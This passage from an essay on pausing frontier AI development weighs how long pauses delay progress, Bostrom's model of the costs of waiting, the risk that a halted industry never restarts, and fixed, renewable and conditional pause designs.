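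Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent of Lifland's. Both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AIs for research than on the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Forecasts that change this much in a few months are a poor basis for choosing between a 60-day wait and a 90-day one, but the general finding that short waits lead to short delays seems fairly safe.

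Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion by multiplication. If six more generations of Anthropic's models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He calls the figure of six generations optimistic, as there may be fewer left, and he also assumes that no progress takes place during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for its rivals, and objects that Amodei will adopt the longer waits only if those rivals do too.

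Amodei defends the six weeks as substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair measure of what Anthropic gives up, but two or three days are no use to a society trying to decide what it wants from AI. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called earlier, temporary changes of pace by Anthropic and OpenAI a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

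Limiting computing power could have a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of companies' chips that goes to research on new capabilities, with auditors checking how the chips are used. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, about as long as an expert review. They expect a year to be too short to prevent the worst outcomes, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

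### What a longer wait costs

Even a perfect estimate of how long deliberation takes would not justify a pause of that length. If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 124 million over a two-year inquiry. AI could save only some of them, and a two-year pause on training might delay new medicines by a shorter or longer time, but a long pause could still lead to a very large number of deaths.

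Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares these deaths to the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

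Next he lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. A few values show how it behaves:

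| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only if safety research advances at a moderate pace and the initial risk is high. If research is very slow, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

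Bostrom also argues that researchers will learn most about safety once they have a nearly finished system to study. So he would move quickly until then and be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He measures these delays from the day somebody could launch superintelligence, so they do not directly apply to a pause on training today's models. His model also omits public consent, so two years of public deliberation would count as a benefit only if they made the launch safer.

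The strongest objections are to Bostrom counting only the interests of people now alive, which he measures mainly by how long and how well they live. Many people also want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue, and would accept a longer delay for that. His simplest model has repellent implications too. If an AI killed 97% of people at once and the other 3% lived another 1,400 years, the average remaining life would be 42 years, so the model would rank this above a world without superintelligence, where the average is 40. Critics add that Bostrom leaves out fates worse than death, such as a few people using AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

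Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and accepts that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also mentions his 2003 finding that, once future generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers". Even with these limits, the paper gives good reason to reject any argument for a pause that leaves out the harms of waiting.

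The danger people face in each month of a pause can fall as the pause goes on. Under the rule in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another month of delay is worth taking if that month's research removes more danger from later development than people face from existing AI during the month. If safety research reduces the danger by a fraction *m* each month, a pause of *d* months exposes people to as much danger as (1 − e^(−*md*))/*m* months at the initial level. With *m* at 5%, the first year of a pause is equivalent to about nine months at that level, and the second to about five. The calculation assumes that a developer resumes where it left off. In practice, it would have more computing power by then and could move faster.

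### Would a stopped industry start again?

None of these formulas includes the chance that development never resumes. Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, because each time the date to resume arrives, they prefer to wait a little longer. New officials may also have their own reasons to delay, particularly if they are young and healthy enough to wait for decades.

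An industry can also lose the ability to restart. American electricity companies started building almost no nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. The first two built after that gap, at Vogtle in Georgia, were finished seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because suppliers and builders were out of practice. During a halt, AI companies would also have to keep paying for data centres while their chips became outdated.

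Biotechnologists restarted easily after the short halt on recombinant DNA. New Zealand's moratorium on GM crops is a poor test of whether an industry can restart, because the country had no commercial growers. During a pause of a year or two on training larger models, AI companies would still have products to sell and engineers to maintain them, so the industry would almost certainly survive. It is more plausible that the industry would fail to recover from a decade-long halt, which may be one reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt for that length of time, as *AI 2040* does.

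### Fixed, renewable and conditional pauses

Since nobody can predict how long an inquiry into AI would take, it matters a great deal how a pause ends. A *fixed* pause ends on a set date, and a *renewable* one does too unless legislators vote to extend it. A conditional pause could end when the inquiry publishes its report. Had each of the six public inquiries taken place during a pause, the designs would have compared like this:

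| Design | Inquiries that finish before the pause ends | Average extra wait after they report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 2 years | 4 of 6 | 5 months |
| Fixed, 4 years | 6 of 6 | 22 months |
| 1 year, renewable | 6 of 6 | 4 months |
| Conditional on the report | 6 of 6 | None |

A fixed pause is either too short for some inquiries or much too long for most of them. Renewable and conditional pauses adapt to how long an inquiry takes, but the table makes them look better than they are. It is based on the assumption that legislators renew a pause only while an inquiry is under way, and that governments lift a conditional pause on the day the report appears. The Swiss halt on GM crops and the American halt on fetal tissue research both continued for years after the experts had reported.

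A renewable pause still has the advantage that its supporters have to win a vote each time to renew it, whereas opponents of an open-ended conditional pause have to find the votes to end it. The choice of condition also matters, because people can argue indefinitely about whether there is a scientific consensus on safety, but not about whether a commission has published its report or an agency has issued its rules.

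Amodei would make a pause depend on conditions, letting the government block models that reach a dangerous level of capability until safety has improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but thinks officials would face contested judgements because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He would rather rely on limits to computing power, which inspectors can measure. In Bostrom's model, a policy that responds to safety tests does better than any fixed date, which supports using conditions in principle. But the tests he imagines can rarely distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one, and a government might reasonably accept the lower risk but refuse the higher.

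Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that conditions in an international agreement are also difficult because deciding who may take the next step, and when, is harder than stopping everyone, which he calls "red-lighting". Countries that approve each other's models may have to share algorithms and other secrets, and the approving body could gain dangerous power over AI. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, still wants governments to build the ability to stop, so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse.

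Some policies would slow AI development without halting it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against an absolute pause because nobody knows exactly when extra time will be most valuable. It suggests limits that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that regulators can change. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies initially wait ten days before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait could rise to 90 days as problems became harder to find, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Regulators could adjust measures like these, so they would not have to guess the right length in advance, but a public inquiry would have less time than a halt would give it.

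Two rival countries may not be able to renew a pause indefinitely, even if both obey it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified 36-month pause during which computing power keeps growing. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of compliance it would need fewer than six, so the leader would have much less time to respond to cheating. On the paper's main assumptions, the last review at which the countries could sustain the pause comes at about month 19, or month 25 if safety research keeps pace. Even the slowest of the five expert reviews would be finished by month 19, but the typical public inquiry would need three more months.
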